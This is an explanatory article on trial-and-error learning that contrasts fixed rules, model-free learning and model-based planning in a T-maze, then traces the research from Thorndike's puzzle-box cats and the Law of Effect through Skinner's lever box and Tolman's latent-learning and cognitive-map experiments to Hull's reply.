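# Trial-and-error learning without a model: from bacteria and flatworms to the Law of Effect, and how it differs from planning ahead

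## What separates a fixed rule, learning from results, and planning

Trial-and-error learning is a lasting change in behaviour that occurs when an animal or machine tries actions and keeps those followed by good results. Psychologists study it in rats and people, and biologists have looked for it in worms and single cells. Computer scientists build it into programs and call it reinforcement learning, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Collins, 2024) defines as learning how to behave from simple signals of how good or bad something is. A system that learns this way has to act before it can learn from the result, whereas a planner compares the predicted consequences of possible actions before performing any of them. The two often end in the same action, and either is easy to mistake for a simpler fixed rule that lets an animal search well without learning anything.

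### One maze, three animals

A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a junction, with one arm to the left and one to the right. Put cheese at the end of the left arm and grain at the end of the right, and suppose that to a hungry animal the cheese is worth 10 and the grain 4. The animal walks up the corridor, turns, eats what it finds and goes back to the start for another trip. The food is its reward: the event, or the signal in an animal or machine, that strengthens the action before it. (The older animal literature uses the word reinforcement.)

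An animal's policy is whatever determines which way it turns. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as "the rule the agent uses to select actions", where an agent is whatever acts. Formally, a policy gives a probability to each possible action in each situation, so "always left at the junction" and "left nine times in ten" are both policies. Every animal in the maze has a policy, but animals differ in whether experience changes it and in what information they need to follow it.

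A fixed rule is a policy that experience never changes. Suppose an animal's rule is to keep going while the smell of food grows stronger, and otherwise to turn in a random direction. The smell grows as the animal walks up the corridor, so it keeps walking until it meets the wall at the junction. There the smell stops growing, so the animal turns at random. If it heads back down the corridor, the smell fades and it turns again. Once it enters either arm, the smell grows and it carries on to the food. If both foods smell equally strong, the animal eats cheese on about half its trips and grain on the other half, for an average of 7, and the average will still be 7 after a thousand trips. The animal remembers only how strong the smell was a moment ago, and it overwrites that at every step, so it stores nothing about the arms.

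Another animal stores two numbers, one for turning left at the junction and one for turning right. Each is a value, an estimate of how much reward follows from an action (or from being in a situation). Both values start at zero, and at first the animal turns either way. After each meal, it compares what it got with the value stored for that turn. The difference is called the prediction error. The animal adds a fraction of this error, set by a short formula, to the value, so a better meal than expected raises it and a worse one lowers it. After enough trips, the values settle near 10 for left and 4 for right. The animal then usually goes left because that value is higher, but it must sometimes turn right to find out whether that arm has improved.

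This is simple trial-and-error learning. An even simpler version stores no numbers, only a tendency to turn left, which each good meal strengthens. Both versions are model-free because the animal learns its values or its policy directly from rewarded experience, without learning or consulting a model.

A model is knowledge of what each action leads to, which its owner can consult without acting. The last of the three animals has one. It has stored that a left turn leads to cheese and a right turn to grain and, separately, that cheese is worth 10 and grain 4. It has no stored value for turning left, so at the junction it combines these facts to work out that left is worth 10 and right is worth 4, and goes left. This is close to the simplest form of planning. Choosing actions by computing their consequences from a model is called model-based. For longer routes, Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based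 decision making and model-free learning*, describe the same process as searching different paths of a mental map for the one with the best expected result.

In a sense the model-free animal predicts too, since its stored 10 is a forecast of how good the left arm will be. But it doesn't predict what will be there, which doesn't hurt its choices as long as nothing changes.

### The cheese goes bad

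The experimenter then adds something to the cheese that causes sickness without changing its smell, and feeds it to each animal at home, away from the maze. Each animal eats it, falls ill, and no longer wants cheese, so the cheese's value drops from 10 to 0. Each animal then goes back to the foot of the corridor for a single run.

The model-based animal has changed only the value it stores for cheese. At the junction, it repeats its earlier calculation with the new value. Left leads to cheese, now worth 0, and right leads to grain, worth 4, so it turns right. Nothing unpleasant has ever followed a left turn in the maze. The animal has combined two facts it learned in different places, that left leads to cheese and that cheese is now worth 0.

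When the model-free animal reaches the junction, its stored values are still 10 for left and 4 for right, so it turns left, except when it occasionally tries the other arm. It may well reach the cheese and refuse to eat it. The value for left starts to fall only then, when the animal registers a prediction error of minus 10. The animal has to enter the left arm at least once, and usually several times, before that value drops below 4. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) attributes this to stored values being "divorced from the outcomes themselves".

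The animal could not correct the number at home as soon as it fell ill, because it has no way of knowing which number to correct or by how much. Suppose the left arm had held cheese worth 7 and a drink worth 3. The animal would have stored 10, as before. To account for the cheese losing its value, it would have to subtract 7, but it never stored the 7 and the 3 separately. Drummond and Niv note that stored values in general are sums of expected rewards, and that the breakdown of each sum is not stored.

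The fixed-rule animal still enters either arm with equal chance, and its average falls from 7 to 2. It stores nothing that the news could change. If the doctored cheese had smelled wrong, the animal might have turned away on the spot, but it would have reacted the same way on every later trip, without learning from the earlier ones.

A model helps an animal respond to a change only if the animal learns of the change. If someone swaps the two foods overnight, unseen, a model-based animal will set off for the wrong arm like any other. If it watches the swap through a wire screen, it can change the two links in its model (left now leads to grain, right to cheese) and leave the worth of each food alone. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe this as a local change with global effects. A person who hears that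 a road is closed alters only that road in the model, and the next calculation changes the worth of every route that used it. Psychologists have run versions of the spoiled-food test on rats since 1981, under the name outcome devaluation.

### Instrumental and classical conditioning

In the maze, what the animal gets depends on what it does. It finds cheese if it turns left and grain if it turns right. Learning under this arrangement is called instrumental, or operant, conditioning. In classical conditioning, the animal learns that one event predicts another, regardless of what it does. For example, if an experimenter rings a bell and then drops grain into the starting place whatever the animal is doing, the animal will come to expect grain when it hears the bell. At the sound, it may start to drool or hurry to the spot where the grain lands.

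Learning from the results of an action can look the same as learning that a signal predicts food. An animal that hurries to the food spot when a bell sounds may seem to have learned that hurrying brings food, even though hurrying never brought it any. To find out which kind of learning produced the behaviour, an experimenter has to remove the link between the action and the food and see whether the behaviour still develops.

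The distinction between classical and operant conditioning does not line up with the one between model-free and model-based learning. An animal might learn that the bell predicts grain in particular, or it might only attach a value to the bell. Likewise, it might learn that a left turn leads to grain, or only attach a value to turning left. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on an internet forum, reasonably questions whether the difference between classical and operant conditioning marks anything important inside the rat, even though it matters enormously to the experimenter, who has to build the apparatus.

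### What each system costs

A maze with one junction is too small to show why an animal would use stored values when it could have a model. If every route instead passes through ten junctions, with a left or right turn at each, and ends in a different box, the maze has 1,023 junctions, 2,046 possible turns and 1,024 boxes.

| | Fixed rule | Stored values | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the animal stores | the last smell reading | 2,046 values, one for each turn | where each of 2,046 turns leads, and the worth of each food |
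| What it compares before the first turn | two smell readings | two values | up to 1,024 routes |
| Trips before a find in a far box can affect the first turn | it never does | ten by the same route, in the simplest version | one |

The fixed rule needs no practice, almost no memory and only one comparison per step, but an animal that follows it never improves with experience.

Stored values make choosing easy but take many trips to learn. At each junction, the animal compares two numbers and takes the turn with the larger one, however long the maze is. In the simplest version, though, it updates each turn's value from the value of the junction that turn leads to, so the effect of finding a good box spreads back towards the start one turn per trip. With a model, as Daw and colleagues point out, a single experience can immediately affect the estimated value of every action in the task.

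Planning is demanding for a model-based animal because each further junction doubles the number of routes. Daw and colleagues note that a deep search takes memory and time and is prone to error. Small errors in the model also add up along a route. If the animal remembers each link correctly 95 times in 100, it will remember all of a ten-link route correctly only about 60 times in 100. It can save work by examining only some of the routes, but it may then miss the best one.

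Which kind of learner does better depends on the task. Stored values suit a maze that stays the same and that the animal runs every day, while a model suits one that changes or that the animal has seen only a few times, as long as the routes are short. A learner can also use both. Drummond and Niv cite the reports of expert chess players, who seldom plan many moves ahead in the middle of a game and rely instead on a practised sense of which positions are good, but work through all the relevant replies near the end. They also mention another method for an animal with hardly any experience of a task, which is to recall a particular past trip that went well and repeat it.

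### Two cautions

An animal can search by trial and error, in the everyday sense, without learning. The fixed-rule animal tries a direction, drops it when the smell fades, and tries another until it reaches food. A learner would do better on its twentieth trip than on its first, but this animal does not, because it remembers each smell reading for only one step and the policy that uses the reading stays the same.

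Clever-looking behaviour also doesn't show which system produced it. While the cheese was good, both learning animals turned left on nearly every trip, and nobody could have told them apart by watching. Stored values can even produce what looks like foresight. If a crumb worth 1 is placed at the mouth of the right arm, in plain view from the junction, the trained model-free animal will still compare its stored values of 10 and 5 and go to the cheese, which looks like giving up a small gain now for a larger one later.

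Mistakes are also weak evidence, because an animal with a good model may fail to use it, as people sometimes do. Drummond and Niv describe someone who has moved house and, deep in conversation with a friend, turns towards the old address. On the first run after the cheese goes bad, a planner would turn right, but the fixed-rule animal has an even chance of doing the same, so we can learn very little from one run by one animal.

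Real animals may not divide neatly into these types. Dolan and Dayan, reviewing the research on goal-directed and habitual control, regard the two as ends of "what is likely to be a spectrum", and Kool and colleagues report that people's choices in a laboratory task show signs of both. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* is more sceptical, and treats the split between model-based and model-free as one that comes naturally to people who work on AI, whether or not it matters in the brain. That warning is fair, but the spoiled-cheese test still works, because it depends only on whether an animal can use information from outside the maze to change its choice before it has made the bad trip, and not on how its brain does this.

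## Thorndike's cats and the Law of Effect, 1898 to 1938

In the late nineteenth century, most of the evidence about animal minds came from stories about clever pets. George Romanes, a British naturalist, published a large collection of them in 1882. One concerned his coachman's cat, which opened a stable door by hanging from the handle with one paw, pressing the thumb latch with the other and pushing at the doorpost with its hind legs. Romanes thought such cats had watched people open doors and reasoned, "If a hand can do it, why not a paw?" His explanation implies that the cat planned how to open the door before trying it.

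In *Animal Intelligence* (1898), a monograph he wrote as a student at Columbia University, Edward Thorndike objected that stories like this one were a biased sample. Dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody writes to a scientific magazine about it, but when one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story spreads at once. Even a careful observer had usually seen one animal once and knew nothing of its history. That missing history is the main problem with the story of the coachman's cat, because someone who sees only the finished performance can't tell whether the cat worked out what to do or hit on it by accident and kept doing it.

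### Accidents that animals keep

The idea that animals learn to repeat movements that happen to help them was already familiar. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain had set it out in 1859. In Victorian Web's summary of his account, an animal in pain may happen to make a movement that relieves the pain. It continues the movement while the pain lasts, comes to associate the two, and repeats the movement later.

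Lloyd Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (first published in 1894), described such an accident turning into a habit. His fox terrier, Tony, wanted to get out into the road. On an early outing he ran up and down a low wall for three or four minutes, putting his head between the railings to look out. He happened to put his head under the gate latch and lifted the latch. He had already begun looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate swinging open and bolted through. From then on Morgan waited for Tony to open the gate himself. The dog needed about a dozen outings, over nearly three weeks, before he went straight to the right gap. In a later retelling in *The Animal Mind*, Morgan adds that Tony always lifted the latch with the back of his head, and that he couldn't teach the dog to use his muzzle, even with a great many biscuits.

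Tony learned to carry a stick with a heavy knob by gripping it in the middle at first and, after an hour or two, near the knob. Morgan called this process "one of trial and error", and the phrase remained in use. His general rule, which psychologists call Morgan's canon, was never to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will account for it. Radick (2000) notes that observers have appealed to the canon ever since when they explain clever behaviour by trial and error rather than planning. The rule is a good guard against Romanes's kind of storytelling, but it favours the lower process whenever both explanations fit the evidence. If a dog planned what it did, and trial and error could also explain it, the canon would give the wrong answer.

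### Trying without learning

One of Morgan's students watched a Scotch staghound that people often shut out. The dog scratched violently all over the door, from the top down, until a paw struck the handle of the latch. It got in this way for about three years, but Morgan reports that it opened the door no more easily at the end than at the beginning.

Herbert Jennings, an American zoologist, found something similar in single-celled animals. His *Contributions to the Study of the Behavior of Lower Organisms* (1904) tested a theory of forced movements, or tropisms, whose best-known champion was the physiologist Jacques Loeb. According to this theory, heat or light from one side makes the swimming organs on that side beat harder or more weakly than those on the other. The animal turns, like a rowing boat when one oar pulls harder, until both sides feel the stimulus equally. Its ordinary forward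 swimming then carries it directly towards or away from the source.

Jennings put large numbers of a single-celled animal, *Oxytricha fallax*, into a glass trough about three inches long, warmed one end and watched individuals through a microscope. The crowd moved to the cool end, as Loeb's theory predicts, but the individuals did not turn to face it. An animal that met the heat swam backwards for a moment, circling to its right, and then went forward again, still turning right. It repeated this if it was still in warm water. Once it happened to be pointing towards the cool end, it met no more heat and kept going.

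Jennings called this the method of trial and error. *Differential Sensitiveness, Species Memory and Simulation of Death*, a book chapter on the same dispute, objects that the animal is only obeying a few simple laws. The two descriptions are compatible. Jennings's observations count against Loeb's steering mechanism, at least in *Oxytricha*, but they give no sign that an animal backed and turned any better after long practice. It was following a fixed rule, like the smell-following animal in the T-maze. (Jennings had a better candidate for a single cell that changes with experience in *Stentor*, another pond animal.)

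### The puzzle boxes

Thorndike wanted to watch animals learn a clever act from start to finish, many times over, using animals new to the task. He shut a hungry cat in a box that it could open with a simple movement, left food in sight outside and timed the escape. A typical box was about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high, with bars across the front. In box A, a wire loop hung at the front, six inches above the floor, and a string ran from it over a pulley to the bolt on the door. If the cat clawed or bit the loop, or rubbed against it in the right way, the bolt came free and a weight pulled the door open. Other boxes had a button to turn, a lever to press or a thumb latch like the one in Romanes's story, and some required two or three separate acts.

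Thorndike kept the loop or lever away from the widest gaps between the bars, because a cat attacks those first and would have found it too easily. He used cats in a state of "practically utter hunger". If a cat failed to escape, he took it out, usually after ten or fifteen minutes, and did not feed it.

Most of the cats fought to get out. They clawed, bit and squeezed at every opening for eight or ten minutes at a stretch and paid little attention to the food. Eventually a paw caught the loop. Two cats, one old and one sluggish, struggled so little that Thorndike had to let them out and feed them a few times before they would try at all.

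Cat 12, a kitten a few months old, had already learned a button box and a lever box when Thorndike put it in box A. He recorded these times over 24 trials:

| Trials | Seconds to escape | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 160, 30, 90, 60, 15, 28 | 64 |
| 7 to 12 | 20, 30, 22, 11, 15, 20 | 20 |
| 13 to 18 | 12, 10, 14, 10, 8, 8 | 10 |
| 19 to 24 | 5, 10, 8, 6, 6, 7 | 7 |

Every cat Thorndike tried in box A learned to escape from it. Only three of the eight he tried in the thumb-latch box learned to do so. Cat 1 once got out of that box in 50 seconds, but it failed on most of its later trials, including the last, which lasted an hour. Cat 6 got out eleven times and then failed on its last three trials.

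One box had nothing for the cat to operate. Thorndike opened the door himself whenever the cat licked itself or, with some cats, when it scratched itself. The cats learned this too, although licking does nothing to open a door. Over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with one or two movements of the tongue, and Thorndike admitted that he did not know why.

Thorndike also tested whether animals could learn an escape by watching. In thirteen tests with chicks, each bird saw a trained companion perform the act between 18 and 54 times. Only one then did it alone, which he attributed to accident. He also reported that an animal could not learn an act by having someone move its paw through it. Clark (2019), in *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*, observes that the study looks simple in textbooks but contains multiple controls. According to Hearst, Pavlov, whose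 own experiments on conditioned reflexes began a few years later, credited Thorndike with starting objective research on animal learning.

### What a gradual curve can show

Thorndike thought the escape times ruled out reasoning. A cat that understood how a box worked would do the right thing at once on every later trial, so its times would drop steeply and stay low. In complicated boxes he never found such a drop; the times fell gradually, with relapses, and he compared the process to wearing a path smooth. His evidence from cats 1 and 6 is stronger. If either had worked out what the latch did, it should not have lost the solution after using it half a dozen times.

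The slope of the curves is weaker evidence than he supposed, partly because the cats often had nothing to reason from. In one box the string ran outside the walls, where it was, in Thorndike's words, "inaccessible and invisible from within". The licking box had no mechanism, and a man opened the door by hand when the cat licked itself. A cat that cannot see what a loop is attached to cannot predict what pulling it will do, so even a cat that could plan would have to find the solution by accident the first time. This objection is weaker for the button, which the cats could see and touch.

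Even after its first escape, a cat might be slow to learn a model of the box. It has been clawing, biting and squeezing for minutes when the door opens, and it may need many trials to discover which movement opened it. Its escape times would then fall gradually even if it was learning that pulling the loop opens the door.

Averaging can also make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose ten cats all start at 100 seconds and each drops suddenly to 10, the first cat on the second trial, the next on the third, and so on. The group's average would fall by 9 seconds a trial, although no cat had learned gradually. Thorndike plotted each cat separately, so this objection applies more strongly to later studies that published only group curves. In the table, cat 12's averages fall smoothly even though its actual times jumped from 30 seconds back up to 90.

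Thorndike also accepted that an animal could learn a very easy act from a single success without reasoning, and cats in two of his boxes came close to doing so. His concession was reasonable, but it means we can infer little from the learning curve about how an animal learned, because sudden learning doesn't require insight and an animal that learns slowly may still form a model.

Alexander Hill described a more direct test in a 1903 letter to *Nature*, which Morgan reprinted. Hill's household taught a fox terrier, Peter, to open a box by lifting a stiff latch with his nose. They rewarded him with food but never put food in the box. One night they sent him to bed without supper. The next morning they hid a hot grilled bone in the box and watched from an upstairs window. Peter smelled the bone, ran to the box, ducked his head as if to lift the latch, and stopped. He sniffed the box, pushed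 it and went away. Later that day, after a twelve-mile run and a rest, he went straight to the box and opened it. Two weeks later he again failed in the morning and succeeded at noon.

Peter knew how to open the box and knew that it held meat, yet on both mornings he failed to combine the two facts. Hill concluded that the dog had not reasoned, though he also suspected that the strong smell had distracted him from the latch. Peter's later successes could have come from the old habit or from a late grasp of the connection. One dog is not enough to settle the question, and Hill could not repeat the test because Peter now searched the box for food every time. The design is still better than a learning curve because, like the spoiled cheese in the T-maze, it tests whether an animal can combine facts it learned separately.

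### The two laws

Thorndike gave his principle its best-known wording in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), which reprinted the monograph with new chapters. Under the Law of Effect, responses "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction to the animal" become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs. Responses followed by discomfort become less firmly connected with it and less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. Thorndike also proposed the Law of Exercise, under which a connection grows stronger with the number of times the animal makes the response in that situation, and with the vigour and duration of the connection. An act that brings only slight satisfaction can therefore prevail if the animal repeats it often enough.

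In both laws, learning connects a situation to a response. Satisfaction strengthens the connection but is not part of it. The cat in box A learns to claw when it sees the inside of the box, but the law does not require it to remember that clawing led to fish, so it is learning a policy without a model. Thorndike believed that his two laws explained all learning, including cases that people attributed to imitation or reasoning.

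In Thorndike's account, learning depended heavily on how soon the reward followed the act. He imagined four boxes in which turning a button opened the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He thought a cat would learn the first fastest and would almost certainly never learn the last. He also guessed that each nerve cell keeps close the connections that favour its own life processes and loosens those that hinder them, so that an animal's learning is "an instinct of its neurones".

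### Is the law circular?

Critics complained that the Law of Effect was circular. If "satisfying" just means "strengthens the response before it", then the law is only the claim that whatever strengthens responses strengthens them, and no experiment could prove it wrong.

Thorndike had tried to avoid this circularity in 1911 by defining a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. An experimenter can check that without looking at a learning curve. If a cat approaches fish and eats it, fish is satisfying, and whether fish will also strengthen clawing at a loop is a separate question. The definition works well enough for fish, but less well when the animal has learned to seek the state, because the experimenter is then using one behavior learned through the Law of Effect to predict another.

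The standard reply comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1950 proposed identifying a reward in one task and then predicting its effect in others. If a food pellet strengthens lever pressing, it should also strengthen pulling a chain or turning left in a maze. That prediction can fail, so the law is not circular. It may also have exceptions. Thorndike's cats kept clawing firmly at loops when this earned them fish and freedom, but when licking earned the same rewards, it dwindled to a gesture. He allowed for such cases by listing "the readiness of the response to be connected" among the things that had to be equal for the law to hold. This is harmless if somebody can say beforehand which responses are ready, but it makes the law circular again if they can say so only afterwards.

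### Thorndike drops the punishment half

In 1911 Thorndike treated satisfaction and discomfort as having equal and opposite effects on learning. He wrote that an electric shock was potent if it came just as an animal started down the wrong path, but had little or no effect ten or twenty seconds later. By the early 1930s he had changed his mind, largely because of experiments on people. In one, he showed volunteers a foreign word with five possible meanings and asked them to choose one. He told them "right" or "wrong" and later showed them the word again. Hearing "right" made people noticeably more likely to repeat their choice, but hearing "wrong" made them little or no less likely to repeat it. He found a similar result with chicks that were briefly confined after choosing the wrong passage. He concluded that reward strengthens a connection directly, and that punishment works mainly by prompting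 the learner to try something else.

The evidence did not justify revising the law so broadly. Hearing the word "wrong" is a very mild punishment. The baseline is also a problem, because someone guessing among five meanings would repeat a choice one time in five, but by the Law of Exercise, merely having made a choice should raise that figure. If "wrong" cancelled the increase, it would appear to have had no effect. Later experimenters found that strong, immediate shocks do suppress behaviour, although it often returns once the shocks stop. Reward and punishment still differ, as the revision held, in that a reward identifies an act to repeat, while a punishment only rules one out and leaves all the others open.

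### Skinner's lever box

The puzzle box was slow to use because the experimenter had to put the cat back after every escape, and the recorded time included everything else the cat did as well as the useful act. B. F. Skinner's apparatus, described in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), solved both problems. A hungry rat stayed in a small closed box with a lever on the wall. Each press dropped a food pellet into a tray and moved a pen up one step on a slowly turning roll of paper, so the steepness of the line showed the rate of pressing.

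Skinner first taught the rat to come to the tray when it heard the food dispenser, and only then connected the lever. Many rats began pressing rapidly after one or a few pellets. Skinner saw no need to explain this sudden change by insight, though it might have looked like insight by Thorndike's test of the learning curves. The lever was easy to press and the sound of the dispenser followed at once, so the rat faced little of the confusion that had slowed the cats.

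Half a century later, in *The Behavior of Organisms at Fifty*, Skinner complained that textbooks still described this as trial-and-error learning. He wrote that the rat need not be trying to do anything, and that "my rats learned from their successes", with "neither trial nor error". He was right about trying, since a rat may first press the lever while climbing on it to sniff the wall. Tony first lifted the latch while looking at the road, and Skinner's pigeons would later repeat whatever they had been doing when food happened to arrive. His objection to "error" holds for a box with one lever, where a rat that wanders about loses only time, but in the T-maze the animal with stored values learned from its bad turns as well as its good ones.

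## Tolman's rats and the case for learned maps, 1917 to 1948

A rat in Skinner's box could learn only from presses it had already made, and any animal that learns by the Law of Effect alone has the same limit. Such an animal should learn nothing from a maze run that ends without reward, because no satisfaction follows to strengthen the turns it made. It also has no reason to prefer a good route it has never taken, because that route has never led it to a reward. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, and his students ran a series of experiments in which rats seemed to learn from unrewarded runs and to prefer good routes they had never taken.

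### Köhler's chimpanzees

Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist, had already claimed in a 1917 book that some animals solve new problems by insight rather than trial and error. At a research station on Tenerife, he put fruit out of the reach of chimpanzees and left sticks and boxes nearby. One chimpanzee, Sultan, had two canes, each too short to reach a banana outside the bars. He tried for more than an hour and gave up. Later, while playing with the canes, he happened to hold them end to end and pushed the thinner one into the hollow end of the other. He then ran to the bars and raked in the banana. Other chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a hanging banana.

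Sultan's solution began with an accident, as the escapes of Thorndike's cats had, but he used the discovery before it had brought him any food. Insight is hard to define, except as a solution that arrives suddenly. In 1945 Herbert Birch gave the raking problem to young chimpanzees, most of which had hardly handled sticks, and most of them failed. After three days of playing with sticks, they all solved it quickly. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, doubts that insight is a single psychological process. He suggests that it combines knowledge of causes, abstraction and trying out actions in the head, in a mixture that differs from case to case.

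Dewsbury (2000) writes in *Comparative cognition in the 1930s* that psychologists of that decade studied insight, reasoning and tool use in animals much more than the usual histories of the field suggest. Tolman's designs had an advantage over Köhler's because Tolman's students knew nearly everything their rats had done in the maze before the test.

### Learning with nothing to eat

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, one of those students, ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six junctions. At each junction one path led onward and the other to a dead end, and entering a dead end counted as an error. One group found food at the end of every run. Two other groups found the end box empty and ate later, in their home cages. Blodgett began putting food in the box on the third day for one of these groups and on the seventh day for the other. Their errors had hardly fallen until then, but dropped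 steeply after the first meal or two in the maze.

Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a maze of 14 junctions and doors that stopped the rats from turning back. Rats that found food at the end of the maze every day made steadily fewer errors. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on the data, shows that rats that never found food improved only slightly over 17 days. On the published curves, they were still making six or seven errors a run at the end of the experiment.

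The remaining group found no food for ten days and then found it on every run from day 11. These rats made about seven errors on day 11, before their first meal, and about three on day 12. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* notes that they did as well on day 12 as the rats that had eaten there every day.

By the morning of day 12, these rats had eaten in the maze once. That meal followed a run with many wrong turns as well as right ones, so if it strengthened everything the rat had just done, it should have strengthened the errors too. The animal with stored values in the T-maze would have done no better, since in the simplest version one meal would have raised only the value of its last turn.

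Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning all along where the alleys led but had no use for the knowledge until there was food to reach. He called this latent learning. While the box was empty, the rats had no reason to hurry to it, so entering a dead end was hardly a mistake.

Thorndike's Law of Exercise explains part of the result. A rat that enters a dead end has to come back and take the right path, so it makes the correct turn at each junction at least once on every run. Repetition alone could therefore produce the slow improvement of the rats that never found food, but it doesn't explain why errors halved overnight after one meal.

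Most laboratories that repeated Blodgett's design also found the drop. Two did not, but they used dry food instead of wet mash, which may matter because a thirsty rat has less reason to hurry towards dry food.

Researchers also tested whether rats learn about a reward they don't need at the time. In 1946 Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a maze with water on one side and food on the other. When the rats were later hungry and not thirsty, they still went to the water side. But Dolan and Dayan describe rats that learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for either plain or salty water. When the experimenters later deprived the rats of salt, those that had earned salty water pressed more, even though the lever now delivered nothing. They must have learned something about the salt before they needed it.

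### A blocked path

For their detour experiment, also from 1930, Tolman and Honzik built a maze of raised tracks with three routes from the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest. Paths 1 and 2 shared the last stretch, while path 3 reached the food separately. The rats learned all three routes and came to prefer the shorter ones. When a block closed path 1 near its beginning, they went back and took path 2.

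Tolman and Honzik then moved the block to the stretch that paths 1 and 2 shared. A rat that ran up path 1 and met the block there could reach the food only by path 3. If it had learned only an order of preference, it should have gone back and tried path 2, as it had in training. Most of the rats went straight to path 3. They behaved as though finding one block had changed their estimates of both routes, which a model allows and separately stored values do not. The tracks had no walls, though, so a rat at the junction might have been able to see that the block closed path 2 as well. Psychologists argued over the result for much of the 1930s.

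### The sunburst maze

The rats in the detour experiment had already travelled path 3. In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish tested whether rats would choose an entirely new path. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) gives a full account of the experiment and of the results when others repeated it.

During training, each rat crossed a round table, entered a walled alley on the far side, and followed a path that turned left, then right, then right again to reach the food. A small lamp near the food was the only light in the room. After two days of getting used to the maze, the rats made five complete runs. The next day they found the alley blocked and 18 new paths radiating from the table, ten degrees apart. Path 6 pointed to where the food had been, and paths 9 and 10 were nearest the old alley. A rat that had learned to run in a particular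 direction across the table should have taken path 9 or 10.

Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 36 per cent (about 19 rats) took path 6. Random choice would have put about three on each path.

In 1947 George Gentry, W. L. Brown and S. J. Kaplan copied the maze and the procedure but made all 18 paths the same length, whereas Tolman's group had shortened six to fit the room. None of their rats took path 6. Tolman's group had suggested that more practice would produce more shortcuts, so Gentry's group then trained rats for nine extra runs. Again, none took path 6. In 2018 Stuart and Paul Wilson tested people in a virtual version of the maze, and in one condition they replaced the lamp with even lighting.

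| Experiment | Took the shortcut (path 6) | Took path 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolman and colleagues, 1946, rats | 36% | 9.5% |
| Gentry and colleagues, 1947, rats | 0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with nine extra runs | 0% | 30% |
| Wilson and Wilson, 2018, people, even lighting | 5% | 35% |

Chance does not plausibly explain the first failure. The percentages imply that Gentry's group tested 24 rats. If 36 per cent of rats take the shortcut, the chance that none of 24 would is less than 1 in 40,000. Herbert Birch and S. J. Korn, who kept the shorter paths, also failed to repeat the result in 1958. Only seven of their 12 rats made a final choice, and none chose path 5, 6 or 7.

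The lamp may explain the result, since a rat that associated it with food could have walked towards it without a map. Tolman's group anticipated this objection and argued that rats heading for the lamp would also have favoured paths 5 and 7, on either side of path 6, which their rats had not. But the same observation makes a map less likely. All the paths looked alike and lay only ten degrees apart, so a rat with a rough idea of where the food was should also have chosen the neighbouring paths quite often. When the Wilsons left a light at the goal, path 6 was the most popular, chosen by 20 per cent of people, but under even lighting only one person in 20 chose it.

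The order of turns is another possible cause. In 1967 H. F. Young and colleagues enclosed a similar maze so that rats could not see out. The rats favoured the paths on the right, where the food had been. But they had also made more right turns than left in training, and the preference disappeared when the experimenters equalised the turns.

Kim found no paper in which Tolman discussed the failed repetitions, and reports that psychology textbooks leave them out. These failures make the original result poor evidence that rats have maps, but they don't show that rats lack them. A rat might learn a layout poorly in five runs, or fail to match what it knows to 18 identical openings.

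From his next paper on spatial learning onwards, Tolman mostly used a maze shaped like a cross. A rat starts in the south arm and learns to turn right to reach food in the east arm. The experimenter then starts it from the north. If the rat has learned a response, it turns right again, into the west arm, but if it has learned a place, it turns left, into the east arm. Dolan and Dayan describe later experiments in which rats relied first on place and, after longer training, on the turn. Temporarily disabling the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, disrupted the early behaviour. The later behaviour depended on the striatum, a region deeper in the brain. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about what rats learn partly because they had trained them for different lengths of time.

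### Hull's reply

Tolman's main opponents held that learning consists of links between stimuli and responses. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of the dispute, Tolman joked in a lecture that their theory needed an O for organism after the S and a B for behaviour instead of the R, which made it the "SOB" theory. Clark Hull of Yale gave the theory its most exact form. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts that he wanted to calculate the probability of each response on each trial from quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive, all tied to things an experimenter could observe.

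Hull's school first pointed out that the rats in the latent-learning experiments had received some reward. After each run, someone took the rat from the strange maze back to its home cage, where it later ate. Leaving the maze might have been a small reward for the turns that led to the exit, which fits the slight improvement in the rats that never found food there. The meal at home, by Thorndike's own reckoning, came far too late to strengthen anything.

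Small rewards alone do not explain the sudden drop on day 12. For that, Hull revised his theory. In the version he published in 1952, and leaving out some smaller terms,

tendency to respond = habit strength × drive × incentive.

Habit strength grows with the number of rewarded repetitions, even if each reward is tiny. Drive depends on how hungry the rat is, and incentive depends on the size of recent rewards. Suppose ten days of tiny rewards give the correct turn at a junction a habit strength of 0.6 and the wrong turn 0.4, and that drive is 1. If the incentive is 0.1, multiplying the three values gives tendencies of 0.06 and 0.04, and random variation easily hides the difference. One good meal raises the incentive to 1. The tendencies become 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is ten times as wide, and errors fall on the next run even though the habits have not changed.

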